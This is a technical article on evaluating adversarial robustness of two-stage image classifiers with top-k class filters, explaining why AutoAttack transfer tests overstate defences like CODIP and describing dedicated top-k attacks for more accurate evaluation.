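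The same thing happens within the targeted attack. Torchattacks, a software library that reimplements parts of AutoAttack, tries the next target only on images that the network still classifies correctly. If the attack on the first target makes the network misclassify an image, the library doesn't try the other eight targets on that image.

However, a single run does not necessarily stop at the first success. The Torchattacks version of untargeted APGD completes all the scheduled steps and returns the latest altered image that the network got wrong. A run that changes the prediction at step 10 of 100 therefore has 90 more steps to raise the loss, which may push the true class well below second place. AutoAttack stops early in the sense that, once one attack succeeds, it tries no others on that image.

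The order of the attacks determines which kind of altered image an evaluator mostly gets. Croce and Hein tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network that classified 63.4% of the unaltered images correctly. APGD with cross-entropy reduced this to 31.0%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 27.6%. The first attack alone accounts for 32.4 of the 35.8 points lost, or about nine in ten of the images that became misclassified. Most of the images that an evaluator would pass on to a second stage therefore come from the cross-entropy attack, which tends to push images towards the leading rival class.

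FAB contributes few images, but they are especially poor tests of a filter. Croce and Hein note that FAB returns points on or very close to the decision boundary, where the true class is almost tied for the highest score. Any filter with k of 2 or more will keep the true class unless several other classes are also tied with it.

AutoAttack also leaves some images unaltered. It skips any image that the base classifier already gets wrong, and it returns the original when its attack fails. This is harmless when the evaluator is testing the base classifier, but it can be misleading when the evaluator feeds the returned images to a defence with a filter. If an image's true class ranks second without any attack, the base classifier already gets it wrong, so AutoAttack returns it unaltered. If the defence's second stage then classifies the image correctly, it counts towards robust accuracy even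 though AutoAttack never attacked it.

There can be many such images. The ImageNet ResNet-50 that reached 30.85% under attack mislabels 42.1% of the unaltered images. An evaluator can avoid the problem by attacking those images too, but AutoAttack does not do this on its own.

### Attacking the base classifier alone

An evaluator can apply AutoAttack to a two-stage defence in two ways, and each misses attacks on the filter for a different reason.

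The simpler method is the transfer attack, which runs AutoAttack on the base classifier alone. Following earlier work, Blau and colleagues used it for their main AutoAttack results because they considered attacking such defences directly "computationally impossible". They examined a white-box attack and a dedicated top-k attack separately.

The gradients are sound here, but the attack has the wrong goal. AutoAttack is given an ordinary network with a logit for every class, which is what it was built for, so nothing triggers a warning. It can estimate R(1) accurately, but we can infer little about R(k) from that estimate.

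CODIP with k = 20 classifies 45.75% of the attacked images correctly, so the true class must have been in the top 20 for at least that share of them. AutoAttack therefore often leaves the true class among those the second stage can choose from, but a different permitted change to the same images might remove it.

### Attacking the whole defence

The alternative is to run AutoAttack on the complete defence, including the filter. The attack then has the right goal, since any wrong final answer counts as a success. But AutoAttack needs a score for every class, and the discarded classes have none. CODIP Top-k computes a distance for each surviving class, and an evaluator could use the negative of that distance as the score. For the discarded classes, the evaluator has to make up a score, such as −1,000.

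If rival C is outside the top-k set, its score is a constant −1,000, whether it is about to enter the set or nowhere near it. The gradient of that score is therefore zero and gives no indication that a small change would bring C in. The score of the class that C has to replace also doesn't show how close that class is to leaving the set. Suppose that k = 20 and the attack pushes the true class from second place to twentieth in the filter's ranking. The second stage still receives the class and computes its distance in the usual way, so the score does not reflect the lower rank. If the class falls one more place, its score drops to −1,000 and the attack succeeds.

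Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so they do not reveal this drop. Square Attack uses no gradients, but it relies on the same scores. Because those scores do not improve as the attack gets closer to the drop, it can find the drop only if one of its random changes happens to cross it.

The made-up values also interfere with the DLR losses. The untargeted loss has the third-highest score in its denominator, and the targeted loss has the third and fourth. If k = 2, these scores are −1,000, so both denominators are around 1,000 and the losses shrink to almost nothing. If k = 3, the targeted loss still shrinks this way, because its denominator includes half of the fourth score. If the evaluator instead returns scores only for the surviving classes, targeted DLR cannot run with fewer than four.

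Computation is also an obstacle. Square Attack alone may need 5,000 queries for an image it fails to break. On ImageNet, CODIP with k = 20 takes 133 times as long as the base classifier, so those queries would take as long as about 665,000 ordinary classifications. The white-box attacks would also have to differentiate through 30 transformation steps for each surviving class, and each step already contains a gradient.

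None of this prevents an attack on CODIP's filter alone, since the filter is just the base classifier. Each attack step takes about as long as a step in Blau and colleagues' AutoAttack runs. The attacker only has to change the loss to target the k-th rival.

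## How to build an attack that removes the true class from the top k

A filter that keeps k classes discards the true class c when k wrong classes have higher logits. If r[1], r[2], r[3] and so on are the rivals' logits in descending order, the attack succeeds when

s(c) < r[k].

The difference between the two sides gives the attacker a loss to maximise:

L(k) = r[k] − s(c).

This is the top-k margin with its sign reversed, so a positive value means the filter has discarded the true class. For k = 1, it compares the true class with the highest-scoring other class. Researchers call this version the Carlini-Wagner margin, after an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner. Recent attacks, such as the one in *GreedyPixel* (2025), use it.

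### Running the attack

Projected gradient descent works with this loss if the attacker chooses the rival afresh at every iteration:

1. Compute the logits, set the true class aside and find the rival with the k-th highest logit. Call it j.
2. If s(j) is above s(c), the filter has discarded the true class. Save the image and stop.
3. Otherwise, take an ordinary PGD step that raises s(j) − s(c), and return to step 1.

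The loss uses raw logits, so an overconfident classifier does not flatten it as it flattens cross-entropy.

In the five-class example from the previous section, the defence keeps k = 3 classes and the standard attack left the true class in second place. Suppose that the new attack ends as follows:

| Class | Logit before | After the standard attack | After the filter attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True class | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
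| Rival A | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Rival B | 2.5 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Rival C | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Rival D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-3 margin | 3.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The true class now ranks fourth, so the filter discards it. The margin shrank by 3.2, of which 2.6 came from lowering the true class's logit and 0.6 from raising C's. A's logit fell by 0.7, which doesn't matter because A still ranks above the true class.

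Cross-entropy is also higher at the new end point (1.89, compared with 1.24 after the standard attack), so an attack on cross-entropy could have ended there too, but its gradient kept favouring A.

A margin of −0.2 is small enough that rounding the colour values when saving the image could reverse it. *Fast LapSum* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this problem by checking for success only after rounding the image to 8-bit colour.

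### When the k-th rival changes

The loss depends on one rival at a time, and that rival can change between steps. In the example, C starts as the third-ranked rival, 0.5 below B. Once the attack has raised C above B, B becomes third and the attack raises B instead. The loss is continuous at that point, but its gradient jumps. If the features that raise C also lower B, successive steps can partly undo each other. This probably matters more at k = 20 on ImageNet, where many classes ranked near twentieth may have similar logits. Auto-PGD can make the problem worse because it halves its step size when too few steps raise the loss.

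Averaging over the top k rivals smooths the loss:

average loss = (r[1] + … + r[k])/k − s(c).

If the loss uses the average of the top k rival logits instead of r[k], the kth highest, the gradient no longer changes when two of those rivals swap places. It changes abruptly only when a class enters or leaves the top k rivals. But the average is never lower than r[k], so the loss can become positive while the true class is still in the top k. With k = 3, a true-class logit of 3.0 and rival logits of 6.0, 2.0, 1.5 and 0, the average loss is +0.17 because of the rival at 6.0, although the true class ranks second.

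Capping each rival's contribution fixes this. The attacker minimises

max(0, s(c) − r[1]) + … + max(0, s(c) − r[k]),

in which a rival stops counting once it has overtaken the true class. In the case just described, the sum is 0 + 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5, and the remaining push goes to the two rivals that still need it. The sum reaches zero only when all k rivals have caught up with the true class. Whichever loss guides the search, the attacker should test for success with the exact condition, s(c) < r[k].

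### Searching for the smallest change

PGD searches within a fixed limit. Another family of attacks looks for the smallest change that succeeds, and an evaluator can then count the images for which that change falls within the limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack does this by minimising

size of the change + λ · loss,

where the loss is zero once the attack has succeeded. A search over λ balances the two terms. For a filter, the loss becomes max(0, s(c) − r[k]).

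DeepFool, a faster method, treats the classifier as approximately linear near the image. For each rival i, let f(i) = s(c) − s(i), and let w(i) be the gradient of f(i). The distance to the boundary with that rival is then about f(i)/‖w(i)‖, and DeepFool steps straight towards the nearest boundary. It typically stops after swapping the top two classes, and a step towards one boundary may move the image away from another.

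Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations*, adapted DeepFool to the top-k problem. Their method, kFool, combines the k highest-ranked rivals:

W = sum of w(i)/‖w(i)‖
F = sum of f(i)/‖w(i)‖
step = −(|F|/‖W‖²) · W

The attack repeats this step until the true class has left the top k. Dividing each gradient by its length gives every rival equal weight in the step's direction. With two rivals, the step moves the image closer to both boundaries unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With three or more, the other gradients can outweigh one rival's gradient, and the image may move away from that rival's boundary.

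Tursynbek and colleagues compared kFool with two other top-k attacks on ordinarily trained networks, using k = 3 on CIFAR-10 and k = 5 on ImageNet:

| | Top-k Carlini-Wagner | Top-k PGD | kFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 50% | 99.4% |
| Success rate, ImageNet | 99.9% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Relative L2 change, CIFAR-10 | 0.0094 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| Relative L2 change, ImageNet | 0.0022 | 0.07 | 0.0043 |
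| Seconds per image, CIFAR-10 | 30.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Seconds per image, ImageNet | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

kFool was about 50 to 60 times as fast as the Carlini-Wagner version, but its changes were almost twice as large. At a fixed limit, it would therefore miss images that the slower attack can break, and the defence would look more robust than it is. The poor result for PGD on CIFAR-10 says little about the k-th-rival loss, because Tursynbek and colleagues ran PGD with a different loss. They also tried kFool on adversarially trained ImageNet networks and found that adversarial training helped against top-k attacks as well. Success rates near 100% on ordinary networks therefore do not carry over to the base classifiers that filtering defences use.

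Their experiments with universal perturbations, where an attacker adds the same change to every image, suggest that an objective designed for top-k removal sometimes adds little. An existing method designed only to change the top prediction removed the true class from the top three on 66.0%, 68.8% and 80.3% of test images, depending on the network. The kFool-based version reached 67.2%, 73.2% and 85.5%, gains of 1.2 to 5.2 points.

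### A loss for images with several labels

Some classifiers assign several labels to one picture, such as "person" and "bicycle", and return the k labels with the highest scores. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *$T_kML$-AP*, built an attack on these systems. It minimises the size of the change plus

max(0, highest score among the true labels − (k+1)-th highest score overall).

With one true label, this matches the filter loss above, because when the true class is in the top k, the class ranked k+1 overall ranks k-th among the other classes.

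Hu and colleagues also smoothed their loss by averaging, but over the labels ranked below k instead of the top k rivals. With m labels, they averaged the m − k largest gaps between the highest true score and the other scores. This loss is too strict, whereas the plain average over the top rivals is too lenient. At the successful end point in the five-class example, the two largest gaps are 2.4 (for D) and 0, so the averaged loss is still 1.2. The attack therefore keeps pushing D up, although the filter has already discarded the true class. With k = 20 on ImageNet, the average would cover 980 classes, most of which the attacker does not need to raise. Hu and colleagues limited this unnecessary work by stopping as soon as the exact test for success was met.

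They tested the attack on 1,000 images each from PASCAL VOC 2012 (20 labels) and MS COCO 2014 (80 labels). With k = 10, it succeeded on 98.3% of the VOC images and 100% of the COCO images. Their multi-label version of kFool succeeded on 88.7% and 68.1%, and made much larger changes to the images. The networks were undefended. The test is also sometimes easier than removing a single true class, because when an image has several true labels and k is large enough to hold them all, they count the attack as successful once any one of those labels leaves the top k.

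Their most useful result for evaluating filters concerns a mismatch in k. Hu and colleagues ran the attack with k = 3 and tested the altered images on systems that return more labels:

| Labels the system returns | Success, PASCAL VOC | Success, MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 3.9% |

An attack that stops once the true class falls to fourth place rarely pushes it to sixth. On CIFAR-10, for example, the version of kFool for k = 3 removed the true class from the top five on only 5.0% of images, while the version for k = 5 did so on 99.6%. An evaluator who sets the attack's k too low can therefore mistake a very weak filter for a strong one.

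### Attacks that choose the replacements

A stricter attack fixes which wrong classes fill the top k places and in what order. Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks*, introduced these attacks after measuring how far existing ones pushed the true class down. On a normally trained ImageNet network, the Carlini-Wagner attack with its longer search changed the prediction on every image but left the true class in the top five on 87.0% of them. Ten-step PGD with cross-entropy left it there on only 6.7% and pushed it down to an average rank of 306.5.

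The PGD result shows that a standard attack can easily remove the true class from the top k when it can make large enough changes. PGD attacked an undefended network and changed colour values by up to about 16/255, four times RobustBench's ImageNet limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack looked for the smallest change that worked and stopped just past the decision boundary. A dedicated filter attack matters most between these extremes, when a tight limit and a robust base classifier mean the attack can't waste much of its allowed change on raising the score of the wrong rival class.

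Let t(1), …, t(k) be the target classes in the desired order. Zhang and Wu's ordered version of the Carlini-Wagner loss adds up k terms:

sum over i of max(0, highest logit outside {t(1), …, t(i)} − s(t(i))).

Each term is zero once its target outranks every class that should come after it. The filter attack in the example ended with A, B and C in the top three places, in that order, so this loss is zero if the targets are ordered A, B, C. If they are ordered C, B, A, the loss is 0.7 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.0, even though the filter discards the true class in both cases.

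Zhang and Wu's own method, adversarial distillation, instead specifies the probability that the classifier should give every class. It gives the targets logits of 10, 9.7, 9.4 and so on, and the other classes logits near zero, optionally adjusted for how similar their names are to those of the targets. For five targets among 1,000 classes, without that adjustment, the desired probabilities for the targets are about 33%, 24%, 18%, 13% and 10%. The attack then minimises the size of the change together with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the desired ones.

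With five random targets and a short search, adversarial distillation succeeded on 80.7% of attempts on average, compared with 29.3% for the ordered Carlini-Wagner loss. With the longer search, both reached 100%. In the short search, distillation succeeded on 99.9% of images when Zhang and Wu targeted the five wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, but on only 68.6% when they targeted the five with the lowest scores.

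QuadAttacK, a later method, avoids a hand-made loss. Paniagua, Grainger and Wu (2023), in *QuadAttacK*, write the desired ranking as a list of inequalities. For five classes and the targets 2, 3, 1, these are

s(2) > s(3), s(3) > s(1), s(1) > s(4), s(1) > s(5).

The last layer of a typical classifier computes the logits as a linear function of internal features. The attack uses quadratic programming, a standard method for minimising a squared distance under linear constraints, to find the nearest features that satisfy every inequality. It then takes a gradient step on the image to bring the image's features closer to that target, and repeats both operations.

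Paniagua and colleagues tested ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with random targets and 60 optimisation steps. With ten targets on a ResNet-50, QuadAttacK succeeded on 99.8% of attempts, compared with 10.0% for adversarial distillation. With 20 targets, it succeeded on 25.5% of attempts on the ResNet-50, 59.6% on a vision transformer and 91.8% on a DenseNet-121. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations*, Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu (2025) tested a newer attack, RisingAttacK, with up to 30 targets and reported consistently better results than QuadAttacK. RisingAttacK works directly on the image and builds the change from the directions that most strongly affect the relevant logits.

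An attack on a filter only has to push the true class out of the top k, which is much easier than putting chosen classes there in a chosen order. Five classes can be ordered in 120 ways. Only 2 of these put A, B and C in the top three in that order, 12 put them there in any order, and 48 put the true class fourth or fifth. For k = 20 on ImageNet, an ordered attack has to satisfy 999 inequalities. A filter attack that has chosen 20 rivals has to satisfy only 20, one to rank each rival above the true class, and it can switch rivals at any time.

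An ordered attack that succeeds also defeats the filter, but a failed one is weak evidence that the filter is robust. The successful 20-target attacks on the ResNet-50 had an average L2 size of 7.7, well above the limit of 3.0 in one of CODIP's ImageNet tests, even though the network was undefended. An evaluator who used random ordered targets at that limit could report a high robust accuracy because the attack had to produce a specific ordering that defeating the filter doesn't require.

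### Filters without a usable gradient

The k-th-rival loss works on CODIP Top-k because it uses the logits from before the filter selects classes. Other filters may process the image with an operation that has no useful gradient, such as rounding or compression. An attacker may also want a gradient through the complete defence, including the step that keeps or discards each class.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) for defences that contain an operation without a useful gradient. The attacker runs the real defence in the forward pass, so every output is exact. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces that operation with a similar one that has a useful gradient. For example, if compression barely changes the image, the backward pass can treat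 it as leaving the image unchanged. The gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. In their tests, using the replacement in both passes worked much worse, and sometimes not at all.

For a top-k filter, the operation to replace is a yes-or-no choice. Let θ be a value halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th highest logits. The real filter gives class i a mask of 1 if s(i) is above θ and 0 otherwise. In the backward pass, the attacker can use a smooth version:

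soft mask = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − θ)/τ)).

The temperature τ controls how gradually the soft mask changes around θ. For a class whose logit is 1.0 above θ, the slope of the mask is about 0.20 with τ = 1 but only 0.0005 with τ = 0.1. A very small τ copies the real filter closely but brings back the flat gradient that the attacker was trying to avoid.

The attack in *Fast LapSum* also makes a hard selection in the forward pass and a soft one in the backward pass, but it selects exactly K pixels to recolour rather than selecting classes.

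If no replacement works, an attacker can search using scores alone, without a gradient from the filter. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) describes a black-box attack that submits images, reads the class probabilities and looks for a direction in which a small change moves the true class out of the top K.

For sift-and-refine, the attacker can maximise the gap between the true class's reconstruction loss and the lowest loss in a round. These losses depend on random noise, so the attacker averages the gradient over many noise samples. This technique is called expectation over transformation, and Athalye and colleagues also apply it to randomised defences. For a strict coarse-to-fine classifier, the attacker runs an ordinary top-1 attack on groups instead of classes, maximising the highest wrong group's score minus the true group's score.

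### Attacking both stages

A defence can also fail in its second stage, so a complete attack needs two branches:

- The exclusion branch maximises L(k) and tries to make the filter discard the true class.
- The misdirection branch tries to make the second stage prefer a wrong class while the true class is still available.

For CODIP, the misdirection branch can pick a rival j and maximise

distance to the true class − distance to j.

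The defence returns j only if j passes the filter and has the shortest distance of all the surviving classes. Keeping the true class in the top k makes the comparison meaningful, but the attack can succeed without it, because the defence also gets the image wrong if a step pushes the true class out.

This branch is harder to run because the distances come from 30 transformation steps. Athalye and colleagues warn that defences which run a network repeatedly act like extremely deep networks, whose gradients can vanish or explode. BPDA can avoid this problem by using a substitute gradient in the backward pass. CODIP's distance to a class should be short when the base classifier already gives that class a high probability, so the gradient of s(j) − s(c) is a plausible substitute. The attacker still runs the real second stage in the forward pass and saves any image that this stage misclassifies.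 This attack is stronger than a transfer attack because the attacker checks the full defence at every step.

The evaluator then scores each image by the worse of the two results. An image counts as robust only if the defence classifies it correctly without an attack and both branches fail. AutoAttack combines its four attacks in the same way. Suppose that a defence classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before any attack. The exclusion branch breaks 25 of these, the misdirection branch breaks 30, and 15 images appear in both groups:

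| Scoring method | Broken images | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion branch alone | 25 | 55% |
| Misdirection branch alone | 30 | 50% |
| Worse result for each image | 25 + 30 − 15 = 40 | 40% |

Reporting the lower of the two figures would still overstate robustness by ten points. The exclusion branch misses images on which the filter keeps the true class but the second stage fails. The misdirection branch misses images on which the second stage would choose correctly if the filter kept the true class. A real attacker can choose a different method for each image. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

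The evaluator can save computation by running the exclusion branch first, since it uses only the base classifier, and then running the misdirection branch only on the images that exclusion did not break. Dropping the broken images is safe because every successful exclusion is already an error of the complete defence, which is not true of every image that AutoAttack breaks when it runs on the base classifier alone.

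### How k divides the effort

The choice of k decides which branch has the easier job. In the five-class example before any attack, the options are:

| k | Margin the exclusion branch must close | Wrong classes available to the misdirection branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 5 | Exclusion is impossible | 4 |

The logits determine how much harder exclusion becomes as k grows. Raising k from 2 to 3 adds 0.5 to the margin, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds 2.0, because D's logit is much lower than those of the other rivals.

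If an evaluator reports only the exclusion branch, a larger k will tend to make the defence look better, even if the extra classes cause the second stage to make more mistakes. Testing only the misdirection branch can make a small k look safe, because the second stage has few wrong classes to confuse with the true one. If a developer changes k, the evaluator has to run both branches again.

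## Experiments that attack the selecting stage

Few published attacks target the class filter itself. In one direct test, CODIP's developers tried to push the true class out of the set that their filter keeps. Their main results come from attacks that ignore the filter, but those results also give some indication of how often it discards the true class.

### CODIP under attacks on its base classifier

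Blau and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the base classifier alone and gave the resulting images to the full defence. For CIFAR-100 they used two adversarially trained networks, a WideResNet-28-10 by Rebuffi and colleagues and a larger WideResNet-70-16 by Gowal and colleagues. Both were trained against L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The filter kept 10 of the 100 classes. The last column below gives the difference, in percentage points, between CODIP with the filter and CODIP without it.

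| Network and attack limit | Base classifier | CODIP, all classes | CODIP, k = 10 | Effect of the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi, L-infinity 8/255 | 32.06% | 37.61% | 38.73% | +1.12 |
| Rebuffi, L-infinity 16/255 | 12.47% | 19.72% | 19.87% | +0.15 |
| Rebuffi, L2 0.5 | 38.32% | 45.86% | 47.56% | +1.70 |
| Rebuffi, L2 1.0 | 18.86% | 32.79% | 33.01% | +0.22 |
| Gowal, L-infinity 8/255 | 36.90% | 44.66% | 46.09% | +1.43 |
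| Gowal, L-infinity 16/255 | 13.64% | 23.81% | 23.48% | −0.33 |
| Gowal, L2 0.5 | 40.86% | 51.32% | 53.06% | +1.74 |
| Gowal, L2 1.0 | 17.20% | 37.02% | 36.19% | −0.83 |

At the limit used in training, the filtered defence beat the base classifier by 6.67 points on the Rebuffi network and 9.19 on the Gowal network. But accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62.40% to 57.95% on the first network and from 69.15% to 62.47% on the second.

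On the Rebuffi network at 8/255, DRQ, the earlier defence that examines the neighbourhood of the image, reached 38.22%. CODIP falls short of that without the filter and beats it by 0.51 points with the filter, so a fairly small number of additional exclusions would put CODIP behind DRQ.

In all four pairs of rows, doubling the attack limit reduced the filter's benefit. The reduction ranged from 0.97 points (Rebuffi, L-infinity) to 2.57 points (Gowal, L2).

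### Does exclusion explain the losses?

On the Gowal network, the filtered version did slightly worse than the full one at both of the larger limits. To see why, suppose that both versions receive the same image and that the filter keeps the true class. If full CODIP answers correctly, the true class has the shortest distance of all 100 classes. It then also has the shortest distance of the 10 that the filter kept, and the filtered version answers correctly too. The filter can therefore spoil a correct answer only by discarding the true class. It can also rescue a wrong answer, by discarding a rival that had the shortest distance by mistake. So

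effect of the filter = share of images rescued − share of images lost to exclusion.

A negative effect means exclusions outnumber rescues. At an L2 limit of 1.0, the effect is −0.83 points, or 83 of the 10,000 test images, so the filter must have discarded the true class on at least 83 images that full CODIP would have classified correctly, and on more if it rescued any. At 16/255, the minimum is 33 images. AutoAttack caused these exclusions even though it was not designed to.

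The argument depends on the two versions having run on identical attacked images. They used the same step size and penalty, but CODIP's reported accuracy varies a little even when the settings do not. For one CIFAR-10 network, the main paper gives 74.24% at an L2 limit of 0.5, while *Supplementary Material for Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) gives 74.84% for what appears to be the same configuration. This 0.60-point difference is larger than the −0.33 at 16/255, so that result proves nothing by itself, but it is smaller than the −0.83 and all four reductions in the filter's benefit.

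Exclusion is the most natural explanation for the trend, since a larger limit gives an attack more room to push the true class down the ranking. Some of the decline could also come from fewer rescues, because removing one wrong class no longer helps if a stronger attack leaves the true class with only the fourth- or fifth-shortest distance.

### How far AutoAttack pushes the true class

The supplement also varies k on CIFAR-10, using another network by Rebuffi and colleagues, trained on images changed by up to 8/255. With k = 1, CODIP always returns the base classifier's prediction, so that column repeats the base classifier's accuracy from the main paper.

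| Attack limit | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.33% | 86.37% | 85.79% | 85.63% | 85.21% | 84.86% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 60.77% | 66.45% | 67.12% | 67.12% | 66.97% | 66.96% |
| L-infinity 16/255 | 25.44% | 32.70% | 34.72% | 34.97% | 34.72% | 35.15% |
| L2 0.5 | 66.72% | 73.98% | 75.14% | 75.12% | 74.91% | 74.84% |
| L2 1.0 | 35.01% | 49.67% | 53.30% | 53.55% | 53.31% | 53.32% |

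Blau and colleagues conclude that a larger k improves robustness because the defence then relies more on its transformations. The results fit this conclusion when k rises from 2 classes to 5, but beyond 5 the differences are no larger than the variation between the two papers.

In the k = 2 column, CODIP keeps two classes, so it can correct the base classifier only on images where the true class ranks second. This version achieves 5.68 of the 6.19 points that full CODIP gains at 8/255, or 92%, and 75% of the full gain at 16/255. Nearly all of CODIP's improvement at the 8/255 limit therefore comes from images where AutoAttack left the true class in second place.

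This makes the transfer attack a poor guide to choosing k. Under that attack at 8/255, the two-class filter is only half a point behind the unfiltered defence. But an attacker who targets the filter needs to raise just one more rival above the true class on those images to exclude it, which is impossible against a defence that keeps all ten classes. An evaluator relying on this table might choose k = 2 for speed without learning how easily the filter fails.

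### A ranking attack on CODIP's filter

*Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, by Blau, Ganz and colleagues, is an early version of the CODIP paper, and several of its accuracy figures match the published ones exactly. There the defence is called TETRA and its filtered form FETRA. To test the filter, the team devised an attack called ranking projected gradient descent (RPGD).

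RPGD is PGD with a different loss, which pushes the true class as far down the ranking as possible. A rank changes only in whole steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Blau and colleagues therefore use a smooth approximation of the rank from earlier work on differentiable sorting. Unlike the k-th-rival loss from the previous section, this loss does not depend on k, so a single attacked image can test every size of filter.

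One experiment compared RPGD with PGD on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L2 changes of up to 3.0. The attacks appear to use the same limit. PGD reduced top-k accuracy more at low values of k, while RPGD reduced it more at high values, by up to 5 points. At k = 20, which CODIP uses on ImageNet, top-k accuracy was around 60%, and it was 2.5 points lower under RPGD than under PGD.

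A top-20 accuracy of around 60% means that, under these attacks, the second stage cannot classify about two in five images correctly. This measured upper limit is well above the 45.75% accuracy that the filtered defence reaches under AutoAttack, so RPGD does not refute that figure. The defence's accuracy is roughly halfway between the base classifier's 30.85% and the limit.

A perfect ranking attack would be at least as strong as PGD at every k, including k = 1. If PGD can push the true class out of first place on some image, then the worst possible rank on that image is second or lower, and a perfect ranking attack would find it. PGD's lead at low k therefore proves that RPGD missed such images, although Blau and colleagues interpret the comparison as showing that each attack is best at its own objective. RPGD may well have missed images at k = 20 too, where there was no stronger attack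 to reveal the misses.

The smooth approximation is a likely cause because it can give partial credit for classes that come close to the true class without overtaking it. An attack might then bring thirty rivals close to the true class but push only fifteen past it, when concentrating on the nearest twenty would have beaten the filter. The k-th-rival loss avoids this by targeting the exact point where the filter discards the true class.

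Other losses also target the rank of the true class. Zhang (2022), in *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack*, argues that the usual losses prioritise fooling a network quickly over attacking it strongly. The paper measures an attack's strength by the rank of the true class afterwards, and proposes a normalised form of cross-entropy that changes the logits to worsen that rank. It also challenges the common belief that stronger attacks transfer poorly to other networks. The stronger attacks transferred better when success meant removing the true class from the top k. An evaluator who chooses a transfer attack by how often it changes the top prediction may therefore pick the wrong one for a defence with a filter.

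### From excluded classes to wrong answers

Blau and colleagues use the 2.5 points to argue that CODIP's improvement survives a dedicated attack. They state that the filtered defence improves on the base classifier by 9 to 26 points on ImageNet, so a loss of 2.5 points would be comparatively small. The gains under AutoAttack, in percentage points, are:

| Network and limit used in training | L-infinity 4/255 | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 3.0 | L2 6.0 |
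|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L2 3.0 | 15.82 | 16.84 | 14.90 | 23.65 |
| WideResNet-50-2, L2 3.0 | 16.82 | 19.04 | 15.08 | 25.51 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 4/255 | 11.49 | 9.85 | 10.97 | 4.03 |
| WideResNet-50-2, L-infinity 4/255 | 10.64 | 12.60 | 13.15 | 4.03 |

Fourteen of the sixteen gains fit the stated range. The other two are only 4.03 points each, so a loss of 2.5 points would remove more than half of either gain.

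The two largest gains are also at an L2 limit of 6.0, twice the limit used to train the network and, it seems, twice the limit used in the RPGD test. On CIFAR-100, doubling the limit reduced the filter's benefit every time. The same probably applies to ImageNet, and the loss from a dedicated attack at 6.0 could be much more than 2.5 points.

Even for the network and limit that Blau and colleagues tested, subtracting 2.5 points from the gain gives only a rough estimate, because the 2.5 points are a difference in top-20 accuracy between RPGD and PGD, while the gain is a difference in final accuracy under AutoAttack. Excluding the correct class lowers final accuracy only if the second stage would otherwise have chosen it, so the loss may be smaller than 2.5 points.

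It may also be larger, because the two attacks can succeed on different images. Suppose that PGD removes the true class from the top 20 on 400 of 1,000 images and RPGD on 425. The difference is 2.5 points. If the two groups have 350 images in common, an attacker who tries both methods removes the true class on

400 + 425 − 350 = 475

images, and the ceiling falls to 52.5%. If RPGD succeeds on all 400 of PGD's images, the ceiling stays at 57.5%. The published totals fit both cases.

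This version of the paper reports only top-k accuracy for the RPGD images. Running the complete defence on them would have avoided the estimate. This would have taken little extra work, since Blau and colleagues had already run the filtered defence on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for each of the sixteen combinations in the table. Taking the worse of the AutoAttack and RPGD results for each image would then have given a single robust accuracy covering both attacks.

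That figure would still leave out deliberate attacks on the second stage. A different control experiment in the same paper shows that the distances can fail even without a filter. When Blau and colleagues applied full CODIP to an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it correctly classified 93.04% of unaltered images but only 1.11% of images perturbed within an L-infinity limit of 8/255. All ten classes were available, so every error came from the second stage. An adversarially trained network is much harder to mislead in this way, but this test does not measure how much an attacker could reduce its accuracy by targeting its distances.

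### Fewer classes and separate networks

Unlike CODIP, a coarse-to-fine classifier may use a separate network for each stage, and its first stage has an easier task because it only chooses among groups. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) tested whether having fewer classes makes a network harder to fool.

Qian and colleagues trained versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten classes, nine classes and so on down to two. They reduced the number of classes by keeping one chosen class separate and merging some of the others into a class called "other". A network with fewer classes has fewer boundaries for an attacker to cross, which would make the comparison unfair. They therefore counted an attack as successful only if it moved an image into or out of the chosen class. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

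Reducing the number of classes from ten to six barely improved robustness, but reducing it to four or two improved it significantly. This suggests that a first stage choosing among two to four groups could be more robust. It is weaker evidence about CIFAR-100's 20 groups, which is far more than the experiment tested. The networks also merged classes whether or not they looked alike, whereas a coarse-to-fine classifier usually groups related ones.

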